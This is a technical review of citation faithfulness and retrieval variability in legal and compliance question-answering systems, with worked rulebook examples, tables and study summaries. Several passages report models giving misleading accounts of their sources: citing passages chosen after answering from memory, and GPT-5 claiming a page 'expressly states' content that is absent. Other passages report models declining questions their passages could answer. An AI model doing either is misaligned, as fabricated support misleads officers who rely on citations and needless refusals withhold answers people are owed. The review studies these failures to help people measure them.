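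Whether a cited source is in force depends on the relevant date, so a citation can become outdated after the system has replied. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) examined 78,361 published answers to legal questions and found that 36% cite at least one law no longer in force. Most of these answers cited laws that were still in force when they appeared. For example, an answer of January 1, 2025 quotes the Law on Social Insurance word for word on how many days a husband may take off after a cesarean birth, and a new law replaced that one six months later. But 8,116 answers cited a law that had already lapsed when they appeared. A firm that keeps old answers for reuse should store the version of each cited provision, so that an amendment can trigger a review of every answer that relied on it.

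Readers often can't tell from an answer's conclusion that its source is out of date. A later edition of *NitiBench* gave models either the Thai law in force at the time of a case or the current text. The historical text raised agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points for provisions since amended, and by 4.5 for those since repealed. Among answers that agreed with the court, however, the historical text clearly improved the reasoning.

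### Correct citations that the model did not use

The remaining property, citation faithfulness, cannot be checked by reading the answer and its source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the fact from that document, or it may have generated it from its training data and then picked a document that agreed, and the output would be the same. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. Systems that write the answer first and look for sources afterwards do this by design.

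They propose two tests. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment applies the second test to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. For each question, taken from Natural Questions, the model received five Wikipedia passages.

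In terms of the invented rulebook, the procedure works like this:

1. The model answers "five business days" and cites Rule 7.5.
2. The experimenter copies the words "five business days" to the end of another passage, such as the guidance note, where they mean nothing.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage.
4. If it now cites the guidance note for the period, it has probably matched words instead of relying on what the passage says.

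The phrases copied into the passages were usually two to four tokens long. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations is therefore the highest of three results. It also covers only cases in which the copied phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. The experiment had no control run to show how often the model would have cited the same passage without the copied phrase.

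### The controlled reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, add that control. They run the model on the same passages with and without the planted words and subtract one rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The experimenters chose these passages because they had a citation, so 100% of them were cited without the planted words. With the planted words, 79% to 90% were cited somewhere in the answer, which would look like very widespread post-rationalization without the control. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The model always takes the most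 probable next word, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that statement.

Khan and Bhuyan's base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is much smaller than Command R+. They gave it five passages per question and required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. From each sentence of its answer, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and inserted them into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. They counted a hit only if the matching sentence in the new answer cited that passage. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

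They also tested three search agents, each trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences for which each model followed the planted words.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
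| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the base model's results on Wikipedia questions as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits two of the three question sets, but over all three the base model followed the planted text in 145 of 1,123 cases, about one in eight. The rate on web text is far lower, and the experiment does not show why, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for a rulebook.

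The gap between 57% and 14% is more likely due to the model and the way it cites than to the control or the different way of counting. Command R+ drafts the answer, then attaches citations to short phrases in a separate step, while Qwen attaches one to each full sentence as it writes. The control does not explain the gap, since it leaves the rate for relevant, uncited passages unchanged. The different way of counting explains only a little of the gap. If every hit on Natural Questions came from the answers that repeated the planted words, and only 60% of answers repeated them, the rate would still be only about 23%.

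Training on correct answers did not make citations more faithful. Two of the agents were indistinguishable from the base model. R-Search had higher rates on all four sets, though only the difference on web text was statistically significant. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so the tests could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches, and Search-R1 declined to answer as many as 52% of the questions in one set. Still, the result is what one would expect from the reward, which depends on the final answer and, for R-Search, also on the search steps. Citing the wrong passage does not lower it.

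Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their test results. The altered passage contains the words, so a model told to answer from the passages could cite it because it is following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. The behavior is a problem for compliance work either way, because guidance notes often repeat the words of the rule they explain. A model that cites whichever passage contains the right words may present guidance as the source of a binding duty.

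Measurements inside a model support the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. An early part of the network matched the name in the question with the same name in the document, which strongly influenced the decision to cite. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the main influences. They conclude that the decision to cite can happen alongside the production of the answer without depending on it. They tested only one small model, on questions about single facts such as the capital of Uganda.

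### Whether a supporting passage is enough

When someone checks a single answer in full against the rulebook, it seems not to matter whether the model used the sources it cites. If the officer reads Rules 7.5 and 1.4 and finds that they give a firm with 30 staff five business days, the answer is right however the model reached it. Lawyers often know the answer before they look up the authority for it, and nobody calls their citations unfaithful.

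Whether a system used the sources it cites matters more when a firm tests the system once and then relies on it. A model that answers from memory will pass every test as long as the law stays as it was when the model was trained. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship had to do so in a signed letter. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. A system that had memorized the old requirement and attached the section number would have given correct answers with correct citations throughout 2024. It would have kept giving the same answers after the change, even with an updated index. Only checking whether the system had used the sources it cited in 2024 could have predicted this failure.

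Prior and colleagues used this change in one of their 115 questions on recent amendments. Without any documents, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for applying the right version of the law in 13.9% of its answers, and it never declined to answer. With date-filtered retrieval, the figure rose to 74.8%, still below the 83.5% of answers that reached the right conclusion. These figures do not show how often the model had the new text and ignored it, because the search may also have missed it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found a similar weakness in three assistants on Indian contract law. They scored 80% to 100% on two sets of settled questions, but 50% to 70% on ten cases that depended mainly on a 2018 amendment. The paper suggests that the volume of older case law outweighs the new statute, but this could not be tested, and ten cases is a small sample.

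A passage chosen after the answer is also chosen because it agrees with it. If a model has already produced 72 hours as its answer for the firm with 30 staff, it will find Rule 7.2, which fully supports that. Rule 7.5 would have corrected the answer, but a search for support would not lead the model to cite it.

In some settings it matters where an answer came from. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system to help judges in medical cases. Japanese civil judges must decide on the claims and evidence that the parties submit, and using private knowledge would deprive the parties of the chance to contest it. Ishihara and colleagues would therefore treat an answer that comes from the model's training as inappropriate, even if it is accurate. The paper reports no experiments, and a compliance officer is not bound by a judge's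 duties. But a firm that tells its regulator that an answer came from the rulebook makes a similar claim about its origin.

A firm can run the first of Wallat and colleagues' tests without access to the model's internals. It changes the 72-hour deadline in Rule 7.2 to 96 hours in a test copy of the rulebook and asks the question again. If the model still answers 72 hours and cites Rule 7.2, it is not relying on the text. One test shows little, but a few dozen on the firm's most important deadlines would show how often the model answers from memory instead of the documents.

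### Asking for citations and training for them

The simplest way to improve citations is to ask for them. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested this on US unemployment insurance laws, which vary by state. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor publish an annual comparison of these laws, which the researchers used as the source of reference answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. The system retrieved the five best matches among the state's provisions, and the researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and a citation.

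Adding both requests to the prompt at once raised accuracy only slightly, from 65.6% to 67.1%, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. All the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher on both prompts.

Hariri and Ho checked 30 outputs by hand. The right section was among the five retrieved in 93% of them, but the model cited it in only 73%. In about six cases, then, the model had the right section available but cited a different one or none. More than a fifth of the answers with the right citation were still wrong.

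The prompt also allowed the model to report that no retrieved section was relevant, and told it that this could mean the answer was "no". The model reported this for almost a fifth of the questions, and among those it correctly identified only 12% of the cases where the true answer was "yes". A compliance system with a similar instruction would report that no requirement exists when its search had failed, which is among the most dangerous errors it could make.

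Banks have tried training instead. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that answers customers' questions at more than 40 financial institutions. The model is Google's Gemma 3, trained further on 98,648 examples of questions, passages and answers with citations. In 17,795 of these examples, the passages were on the right subject but did not contain the answer, and the model had to learn to reply "I don't know". The paper puts this share at 22%, but its counts give 18%. The results below are for 258 test questions from three institutions.

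| Model | Citation quality (0–100) | Replied "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, before training | 80.2 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.8 | 20.2% |
| FinRAG-12B | 73.1 | 12.0% |

Katerenchuk and colleagues emphasize that FinRAG-12B beat GPT-4.1 on citations, but the untrained Gemma model beat both. They explain that Gemma cites many passages whether or not they are relevant, while their model cites selectively. That may be true, but a good measure of citation quality should penalize indiscriminate citing. Their measure averages five scores from GPT-4.1, which also judged its own answers, and one of the five is for the clarity and correctness of the answer. None of the five measures whether the model used the passages it cited.

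The training did change how often the model declined to answer. When trained without the bank's own examples, it replied "I don't know" to only 0.4% of questions, and when trained on all the data mixed together, it did so for 46.5%. Training first on public data and then on the bank's data brought the figure to 13.2%. But only 56% of those refusals were correct, which the refusal rate alone does not show. The model still declined many questions that its passages could answer.

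### Checking citations automatically

In September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). Compliance teams that receive hundreds of answers a week will want a program to do at least the first check.

Looking up a citation in the firm's own index is a far safer way to confirm that it exists than asking a model. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 bibliographic references, half of them invalid, and asked which were valid. The models could search the web, but their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The only model above 50% flagged all the invalid references as invalid, but also 88% of the valid ones. Checks against outside databases can also be unreliable. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic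 check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish works that do not exist from works missing from its databases. An index of a rulebook avoids this problem because it should contain every provision.

The date should also be looked up in the stored fields that a date filter uses. A model that has to work out the current text from amending acts often gets it wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models reproduced the amended statute exactly in 50% of cases after one amendment and 21% after a chain of amendments.

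Checking whether a citation supports a statement takes judgment, and Verma's experiment gives the clearest error rates for this task. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them. Fourteen model configurations then had to decide, from the citing paragraph and the text of the cited page, whether the page supported the statement. They caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When it pointed to the right case but the wrong page, they caught 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows how four of the models did on wrong pages in court opinions, with the original prompt and with a stricter one that told them to check quotations and not to treat similarity of topic as support.

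| Model | Errors caught | Valid citations flagged | Errors caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. GPT-5.4 with the original prompt would catch 30 of them and miss the other 20. It would also flag about 124 valid citations, so a person would have to review about 154 in total. The stricter prompt would catch about seven more errors but require 68 more reviews.

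The wrong-page test resembles the problem in a rulebook, where, for example, Rules 7.2 and 7.5 cover the same subject but only one supports the answer. However, Verma excluded statutes and regulations, and a short rule may be easier to check than a page of a judgment. Three legal analysts agreed with the labels in only 84% to 88% of a small sample, so some citations counted as errors may have been valid, and the models may have done slightly better than the figures suggest. Newer models exist, and a firm should test the models it uses.

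The explanations that came with the verdicts were unreliable. In about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the cited page "expressly states" something that was not there. In one case, the page cited for a quotation about reading statements in context actually discussed competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and invented a paraphrase to support it. When a missed error involved a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, and an ordinary text search would have caught those cases. Compliance systems could require a short verbatim quotation with each citation and check it by text search, but this would not catch an answer that accurately quotes Rule 7.2 when it should have relied on Rule 7.5.

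Qian and colleagues built the check into the system. A second copy of the model receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft, and labels each statement as supported, partly supported, unsupported or attached to the wrong source. On 148 statements that two law-trained annotators also judged, 80% of its warnings were justified, and it caught 88% of the weakly supported statements. But using the audit to revise drafts did not work. When the system rewrote drafts until nearly every statement passed the audit, the share of answers that passed the strict test fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

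If a citation leaves a condition unsupported, the label should be "partly supported". For example, if an answer says a firm with 30 staff has five business days and cites only Rule 7.5, the rule supports the period but not the claim that the firm is small. The checker's choice among the four labels agreed only weakly with the annotators', and Qian and colleagues treat the labels as advisory. An officer who sees a warning would still have to read the rule to learn whether the source is wrong or a definition is missing.

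## Why the retrieved context differs between runs

Checking a citation shows whether one answer fits the passages retrieved for it, but the system may retrieve different passages when someone asks the same question again. If Rule 7.5 of the invented rulebook is in the context on Monday but not on Thursday, a payment firm with 30 staff may get "five business days" the first time and "72 hours" the second, even though both answers accurately cite a real rule.

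### Measuring agreement between runs

Suppose a system keeps four passages, and two runs of the outage question return these lists:

| Rank | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 7.2 | Rule 7.2 |
| 2 | Guidance on Rule 7.2 | Rule 7.5 |
| 3 | Rule 7.5 | Guidance on Rule 7.2 |
| 4 | Rule 1.4 | Rule 7.2 (superseded) |

Exact match requires the same passages in the same order, so this pair scores 0. Jaccard overlap ignores order and divides the number of shared passages by the number of distinct passages across both lists, which gives 3/5, or 0.60. The overlap coefficient divides by the length of one list instead, which gives 3/4, or 0.75. For two lists of equal length, an overlap coefficient of o corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of o / (2 − o), so the two figures are comparable only after conversion.

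Kendall's tau compares only the order of the passages that both lists contain. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the three pairs here, only the guidance note and Rule 7.5 swapped, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means that the shared passages kept their order, however few there are.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) combines content and order, and gives more weight to the top of the list. In Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, the definition amounts to

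RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d)

where A(d) is the share of passages that the two lists have in common down to rank d, and p is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight falls with depth. In the example, A is 1, 1/2, 1 and 3/4 at the four ranks. With p at 0.5 and the assumption that agreement stays at 3/4 below rank four, RBO is 0.84. With p at 0.9, a common choice for long lists, the first four ranks would carry only 34% of the weight, and most of the score would rest on that assumption.

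Tied scores can inflate RBO. If software breaks ties by document number, tied documents appear in the same order in both lists, and the two searches seem to agree more than they do. An ordering rule like IBM's has this effect when a firm uses RBO to compare two different systems. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 77% of the results that research groups submitted to an annual web search evaluation between 2009 and 2014.

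None of these measures takes account of which passages decide the question. Thursday's list lost the definition that makes the firm small and gained a rule that has lapsed, but the Jaccard overlap would also be 0.60 if it had lost only the guidance note. A compliance team needs to know how often the governing provision arrives. Here is an invented record of four runs on three questions:

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
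|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a firm with 200 staff | found | found | found | found |
| Deadline for a firm with 30 staff | found | missed | found | missed |
| Which firms count as small | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The per-run rate is 6 of 12, or 50%. The any-run rate, the share of questions on which at least one run succeeds, is two thirds. The every-run rate, the share on which all runs succeed, is one third. A system that found the right provision in two of four runs on every question would have the same per-run rate, but an any-run rate of 100% and an every-run rate of zero.

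The any-run and every-run rates also depend on the number of runs, so they are comparable only between tests with the same number of runs. If a system finds a provision 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it will find the provision in every run 66% of the time in a four-run test and 35% of the time in a ten-run test.

### Repetition, time and configuration

Retrieved context can differ between runs even when nobody has changed anything. It can also differ because someone has added or amended documents, and the firm often wants the results to change in this case. A system that kept returning the 24-hour version of Rule 7.2 after the amendment would be repeatable but wrong. Finally, the context can differ because the firm has changed the system's configuration, such as the embedding model, the chunk size or the number of passages kept.

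*DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model trained to write research reports, separates the effect of time from ordinary variation in search results. The model's developers sent 100 queries to Google twice in quick succession, and twice again about a week apart. The two lists of ten results shared 7.67 on average in quick succession and 6.01 a week apart. So about four results in ten changed over the week, but more than two in ten changed when almost no time had passed. Comparing only the weekly results would therefore overstate how much of the difference came from changes in the web.

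A firm that searches its own documents has far more control than Google's users do. It can freeze the collection, the software and the settings, and then see what variation remains.

### Repeated searches of a fixed index

*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang and Tallent, 2025) reports such tests. Its framework, ReproRAG, repeats a search under controlled conditions and uses the measures above to compare the resulting lists. The documents and queries come from MS MARCO, a public collection of web passages.

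Many developers suspect that the index causes the variation. Comparing a question with every embedding is exact but slow for large collections, so libraries such as FAISS offer approximate indexes. HNSW links each embedding to some of its neighbors, and a search follows these links toward the question. IVF groups the embeddings into clusters and searches only the nearest ones. LSH groups them using random projections. All three make random choices while building the index, so two indexes built from the same documents can differ.

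ReproRAG built each index five times from the same stored embeddings and ran the same queries against it. Six configurations, two exact and four approximate, returned the same results in the same order every time. Moving the finished index to a graphics processor or splitting the documents among four machines did not change the results. The splitting tests covered three ways of dividing the documents and four types of index.

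Wang and Tallent show that searching a finished index adds no variation of its own, but not that two indexes built separately will agree. They fixed the number of parallel threads and the random seed, which determines a program's sequence of random choices, so every build from the same data made the same choices. Their conclusion that they have falsified the common view of approximate search as a primary source of randomness between runs is therefore broader than their test supports. Their framework can also build indexes with changing seeds, but the published table has no separate results for them.

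*The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) found that the links in an HNSW index depend on the order in which documents are added, so separate builds can differ. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) compared an index built in the order of the source file with one built in random order. On one dataset, the random order raised accuracy over the first ten results by 0.83 to 3.71 points, depending on how thoroughly the search explored the links. On another, the gain was only 0.12 points. A firm that has updated its index for years has added documents roughly in order of publication, so rebuilding the index in a different order may slightly change the passages it returns for some questions.

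A compliance team can usually avoid the problem by using an exact index. The Abu Dhabi rulebooks, for example, contain 13,705 passages. If each embedding has 1,024 numbers, comparing a question with all of them takes about 14 million multiplications, which an ordinary server finishes in milliseconds.

ReproRAG tests only dense search, but lexical search has its own source of variation. Large search systems share requests among several copies of an index, called replicas. According to Elastic's *Getting consistent scoring*, an older guide to its Elasticsearch software, the same request sent twice in a row can therefore return documents in a different order. A forum thread, *Different results because of replicas*, explains that each copy clears out deleted documents on its own schedule and counts those that remain when it calculates how rare a word is. BM25 depends on that rarity, so two copies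 with the same live documents can score the same passage differently. The user who raised the problem found that the result depended on which copy answered. Rulebooks are vulnerable to this because every amendment deletes an old chunk. A firm can prevent the variation by sending all requests to one copy.

### Adding documents

Wang and Tallent indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and kept the top 50 results for each. To simulate a growing collection, they then added about 1,980 documents (25% more) without rebuilding the index and reran the queries.

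| Measure | HNSW | IVF | LSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of old top 50 still present | 79.3% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| RBO | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.735 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A loss of 20% need not indicate instability. The old documents make up 80% of the enlarged collection, so if the new ones are just as likely to match a query, they should take 20% of the places. With HNSW, the old documents' share of the places still varied between queries, from 64% to 92%.

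The tau of 1.000 means that the surviving documents kept their order. This is expected, because a dense score depends only on the question and the passage, so adding documents cannot change it. New documents push the old ones down the list, and those near the bottom drop out. BM25 scores also depend on word rarity and average chunk length across the whole collection, so an update can reorder old passages in a lexical or hybrid search. This experiment did not include either kind of search.

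The average poorly predicts how an update affects a particular compliance question, because regulators often publish several documents on the same topic close together. If a regulator issues ten guidance notes on outages in one month, nearly all will match the outage question, and they could push Rule 7.5 from third place to thirteenth. A firm can catch this by asking a fixed set of questions after every update and checking whether any governing provision has dropped out of the context.

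### Changing the embedding model or the number format

Replacing the embedding model has a much larger effect. Wang and Tallent ran 100 queries over 5,000 documents with three embedding models and an exact index, so that only the model could cause differences.

| Models compared | Share of top 50 in common | RBO | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE and E5 | 0.540 | 0.570 | 0.384 |
| BGE and Qwen | 0.454 | 0.486 | 0.338 |
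| E5 and Qwen | 0.432 | 0.474 | 0.322 |

Two models agreed on about half of the results and ranked the shared documents in quite different orders. The Qwen figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because the name given in the paper, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, is that of a general language model, and the Qwen family also has a version trained for embeddings. But BGE and E5, both dedicated embedding models, shared only 54% of their results. Few web passages are relevant to any one query, so much of the disagreement probably concerns passages that would not help with the answer. The test did not measure whether the models found the right passage equally often.

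The same embedding model can also run in different number formats. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits to save memory and time. BF16 keeps the fewest digits. TF32 is a reduced-precision format for certain graphics processors. Within each format, repeated runs of all three models gave identical embeddings. Settings meant to make calculations repeatable did not change the output, and the software ran 10% to 15% faster without them.

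Between formats, the embeddings shifted slightly. Wang and Tallent measured the shift as an L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the two versions of an embedding. They did not test whether it changed any search results, but a short calculation gives a limit. Let q be the embedding of the question, and a and b those of two passages, all of length 1. The score of a passage is the dot product of its embedding with q, so a leads b by

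gap = q·a − q·b

Suppose a new format moves each embedding by a distance of at most δ, to q′, a′ and b′, which also have length 1. The score of a then changes by

q′·a′ − q·a = (q′ − q)·a′ + q·(a′ − a)

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so neither term on the right can exceed δ. The scores of a and b can therefore each move by at most 2δ, possibly in opposite directions, so the gap between them can change by at most 4δ.

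| Format | Shift from FP32 (δ) | Largest change in the gap (4δ) |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 0.000409 | 0.0016 |
| FP16 | 0.000574 | 0.0023 |
| BF16 | 0.00631 | 0.0252 |

A change of format can reverse the order of two passages only if the gap between their scores is smaller than 4δ. In the earlier ordering example, Rule 7.2 scored 0.8412 and the guidance note 0.8409, so any of these formats could swap them. Rule 7.5 scored 0.7930, which is 0.048 below the guidance note and too far for any of the formats to swap them. The published shifts give only one figure for each pair of formats, so a particular passage might move further.

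The typical effect is much smaller than this limit, because a shift in a random direction is almost at right angles to the question's embedding. With 768 numbers per embedding, such a shift changes the score by roughly δ/28, or about 0.0002 for BF16. A change of format should therefore matter only for passages with nearly tied scores.

Near ties matter most at a cut-off. The filter of Deußer and colleagues, for example, ends the list when the score drops by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next. If Rule 7.2 scores 1.000, the guidance note 0.801 and Rule 7.5 0.740, the model receives all three. If the guidance note scores 0.799, the model receives only Rule 7.2. A change of 0.002 in the score of an unimportant passage removes Rule 7.5, which contains the exemption that decides the question.

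Other settings change the context more directly. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) used 500 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs to test different chunk sizes and numbers of passages, with and without a reranker. This table shows the average results for each number of passages. The F1 score measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer.

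| Passages kept | Right paragraph retrieved | F1 score of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.426 |

Muthyam attributes the decline after three passages mainly to the model's difficulty with longer contexts. Truncation may be a simpler explanation for part of it. The prompt put the question after the passages, and the software cut the input at 512 tokens, so some of the longest prompts may have lost the question. The language model, FLAN-T5-base, is also far weaker than current ones.

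The chunk size affected which answers the system could find. With chunks of 80 tokens, 23 of the 500 answers were lost before any search, compared with three at 140 tokens. One reason is that the program discarded every chunk of 20 tokens or fewer. Rule 1.4 of the invented rulebook, which defines a small firm, is shorter than that, so a system that stored each provision separately and applied the same filter would discard it.

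The study also repeated four configurations with three random seeds to test stability, and F1 scores varied by about 0.01. This test doesn't measure ordinary variation between runs, because the seeds controlled only which passages the experimenter replaced with random text, at a rate of 20%, and the language model always chose its most probable next word.

### When the model plans the search

An agentic system usually plans its searches with some randomness, so its queries can differ between runs even if the index is repeatable. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured the effect in a system that Adobe uses to answer questions about product documentation. They ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings. Each question had one documentation page known to answer it.

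The system retrieved the right page in 61.5% of runs. It did so in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions and in every run for 50.9%. It therefore retrieved the right page in only some runs for 18.5% of the questions and in none for 30.6%.

| Result over ten runs | Share of questions | Number, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Right page found every time | 50.9% | 376 |
| Found in some runs only | 18.5% | 137 |
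| Never found | 30.6% | 226 |

The published rates also imply that the system found the right page for the variable questions in about 57% of runs, since those questions supply the remaining 10.6 points of the per-run rate. About four fifths of all misses came from questions where the system never found the right page, and asking those again is unlikely to help. Removing the randomness would make the system more predictable but leave most of its retrieval failures in place.

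The measure is imperfect because a run may answer correctly from another page, or retrieve the right page and still answer wrongly, so Gupta and colleagues also compared the answers. Ten runs give 45 pairs per question, or 33,255 pairs in all, and a language model judged that the answers differed in substance in 8,092 of them, about a quarter. For each of these pairs, the researchers aligned the two runs' logs and recorded the first step at which the logs differed.

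| First difference between the two runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval: number, type or wording of searches | 43.9% |
| of which number of searches in the first round | 20.1% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Same retrieval, different written answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

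For one question about reporting features, one run began with four searches, including one on audit logs, while another began with three that covered only administrative reports. Some differences were more serious. When asked whether a certain product is a data management platform, the system searched the documentation in one run and answered from memory in another. A compliance officer would have no reason to expect this inconsistency.

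The attribution is weaker evidence of cause than it appears in the table. The first difference between two runs may not be what made their answers differ. Pairs with equivalent answers probably also differed in their number of searches, but the researchers set these pairs aside, so there is no baseline. The retrieval share also includes 823 pairs with small differences of wording and no clear point of divergence. Without them, the share would be 33.8%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the shares depend on the similarity thresholds they chose.

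Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) tested causes more directly in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*. A deep research agent runs many searches in turn and writes a report from what it finds. They added randomness to one part of the agent at one step and kept the other parts deterministic. The table shows how often two runs then gave different answers.

| Part with added randomness | At step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 |
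|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the search query | 37% | 36% | 36% |
| Summarizing the results | 58% | 36% | 28% |
| Reasoning from the summary | 59% | 38% | 32% |

Early randomness in reading and reasoning affected the answers most, probably because every later search builds on the first conclusions. Randomness in the queries affected the answers less, but it did change the sources, more at the first step than at the third. This is consistent with the Adobe results, because the number of searches an agent makes depends on its reasoning. Zhai and colleagues reduced the average variation by 22% without losing accuracy. They required the agent to write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed structure, and they generated several versions of the early queries and combined them.

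Small differences between queries can greatly change the search results. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *RE-Searcher*, changed single words in queries by swapping a synonym or by adding or deleting a keyword. The similarity between the new and original results often fell below 0.6, where 1 means the same content. They also ran several agents twice on the same questions. Qwen2.5, an older open model, answered about as many questions correctly in only one run as in both, or more. GPT-4o answered a much smaller share correctly in only one run, so a stronger model seems to recover better from a poor search.

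A firm could make the retrieved context vary less between runs by fixing the first round of searches. For every question, the system would search for the rule, its exemptions and the definitions of its terms, and the model could then add more searches. Gupta and colleagues suggest making such planning decisions depend only on the question, though they have not tested whether this helps.

The Adobe study also compared the agentic system with one that searches once and then answers.

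| Measure | Searches once | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Right page retrieved | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Claims that are correct | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Claims supported by the retrieved documents | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| Completeness of the answer | 74.4% | 97.0% |

The agent's extra searches did not find the right page more often. In the runs that found it, the agent had usually done so by the second step, and in 89.8% of those runs it kept searching. The longer searches produced fuller answers, but a larger share of the claims had no support in the documents. GPT-4o made these judgments, and nobody checked them against human ratings. If they are accurate, the longer searches are worse for compliance work, because a complete answer with unsupported claims takes longer to check and is riskier to rely on. Gupta and colleagues do not give any-run and every-run rates for the simpler system, but it should vary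 much less between runs because it makes none of the planning decisions that differed most often.

### Services that search large or changing collections

Outside users of a commercial search service cannot see its logs, but they can ask the same question repeatedly. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, which retrieves Reddit posts and comments and summarizes them. They turned real posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 questions and sent the whole set three times, about five hours apart. The short gaps left little time for the collection to change, though new posts and votes may explain some of the differences between runs.

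| Measure | Ten large communities | Ten small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Questions with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Median Jaccard overlap of sources | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Nearly identical answers when sources are identical | 89.6% | 74.8% |

The sources were usually either identical or very different. In the large communities, non-identical pairs had a median overlap of only 0.26. When the sources differed, only one pair in 8,657 had nearly identical answers. Goyal and colleagues conclude that essentially all the variation comes from retrieval.

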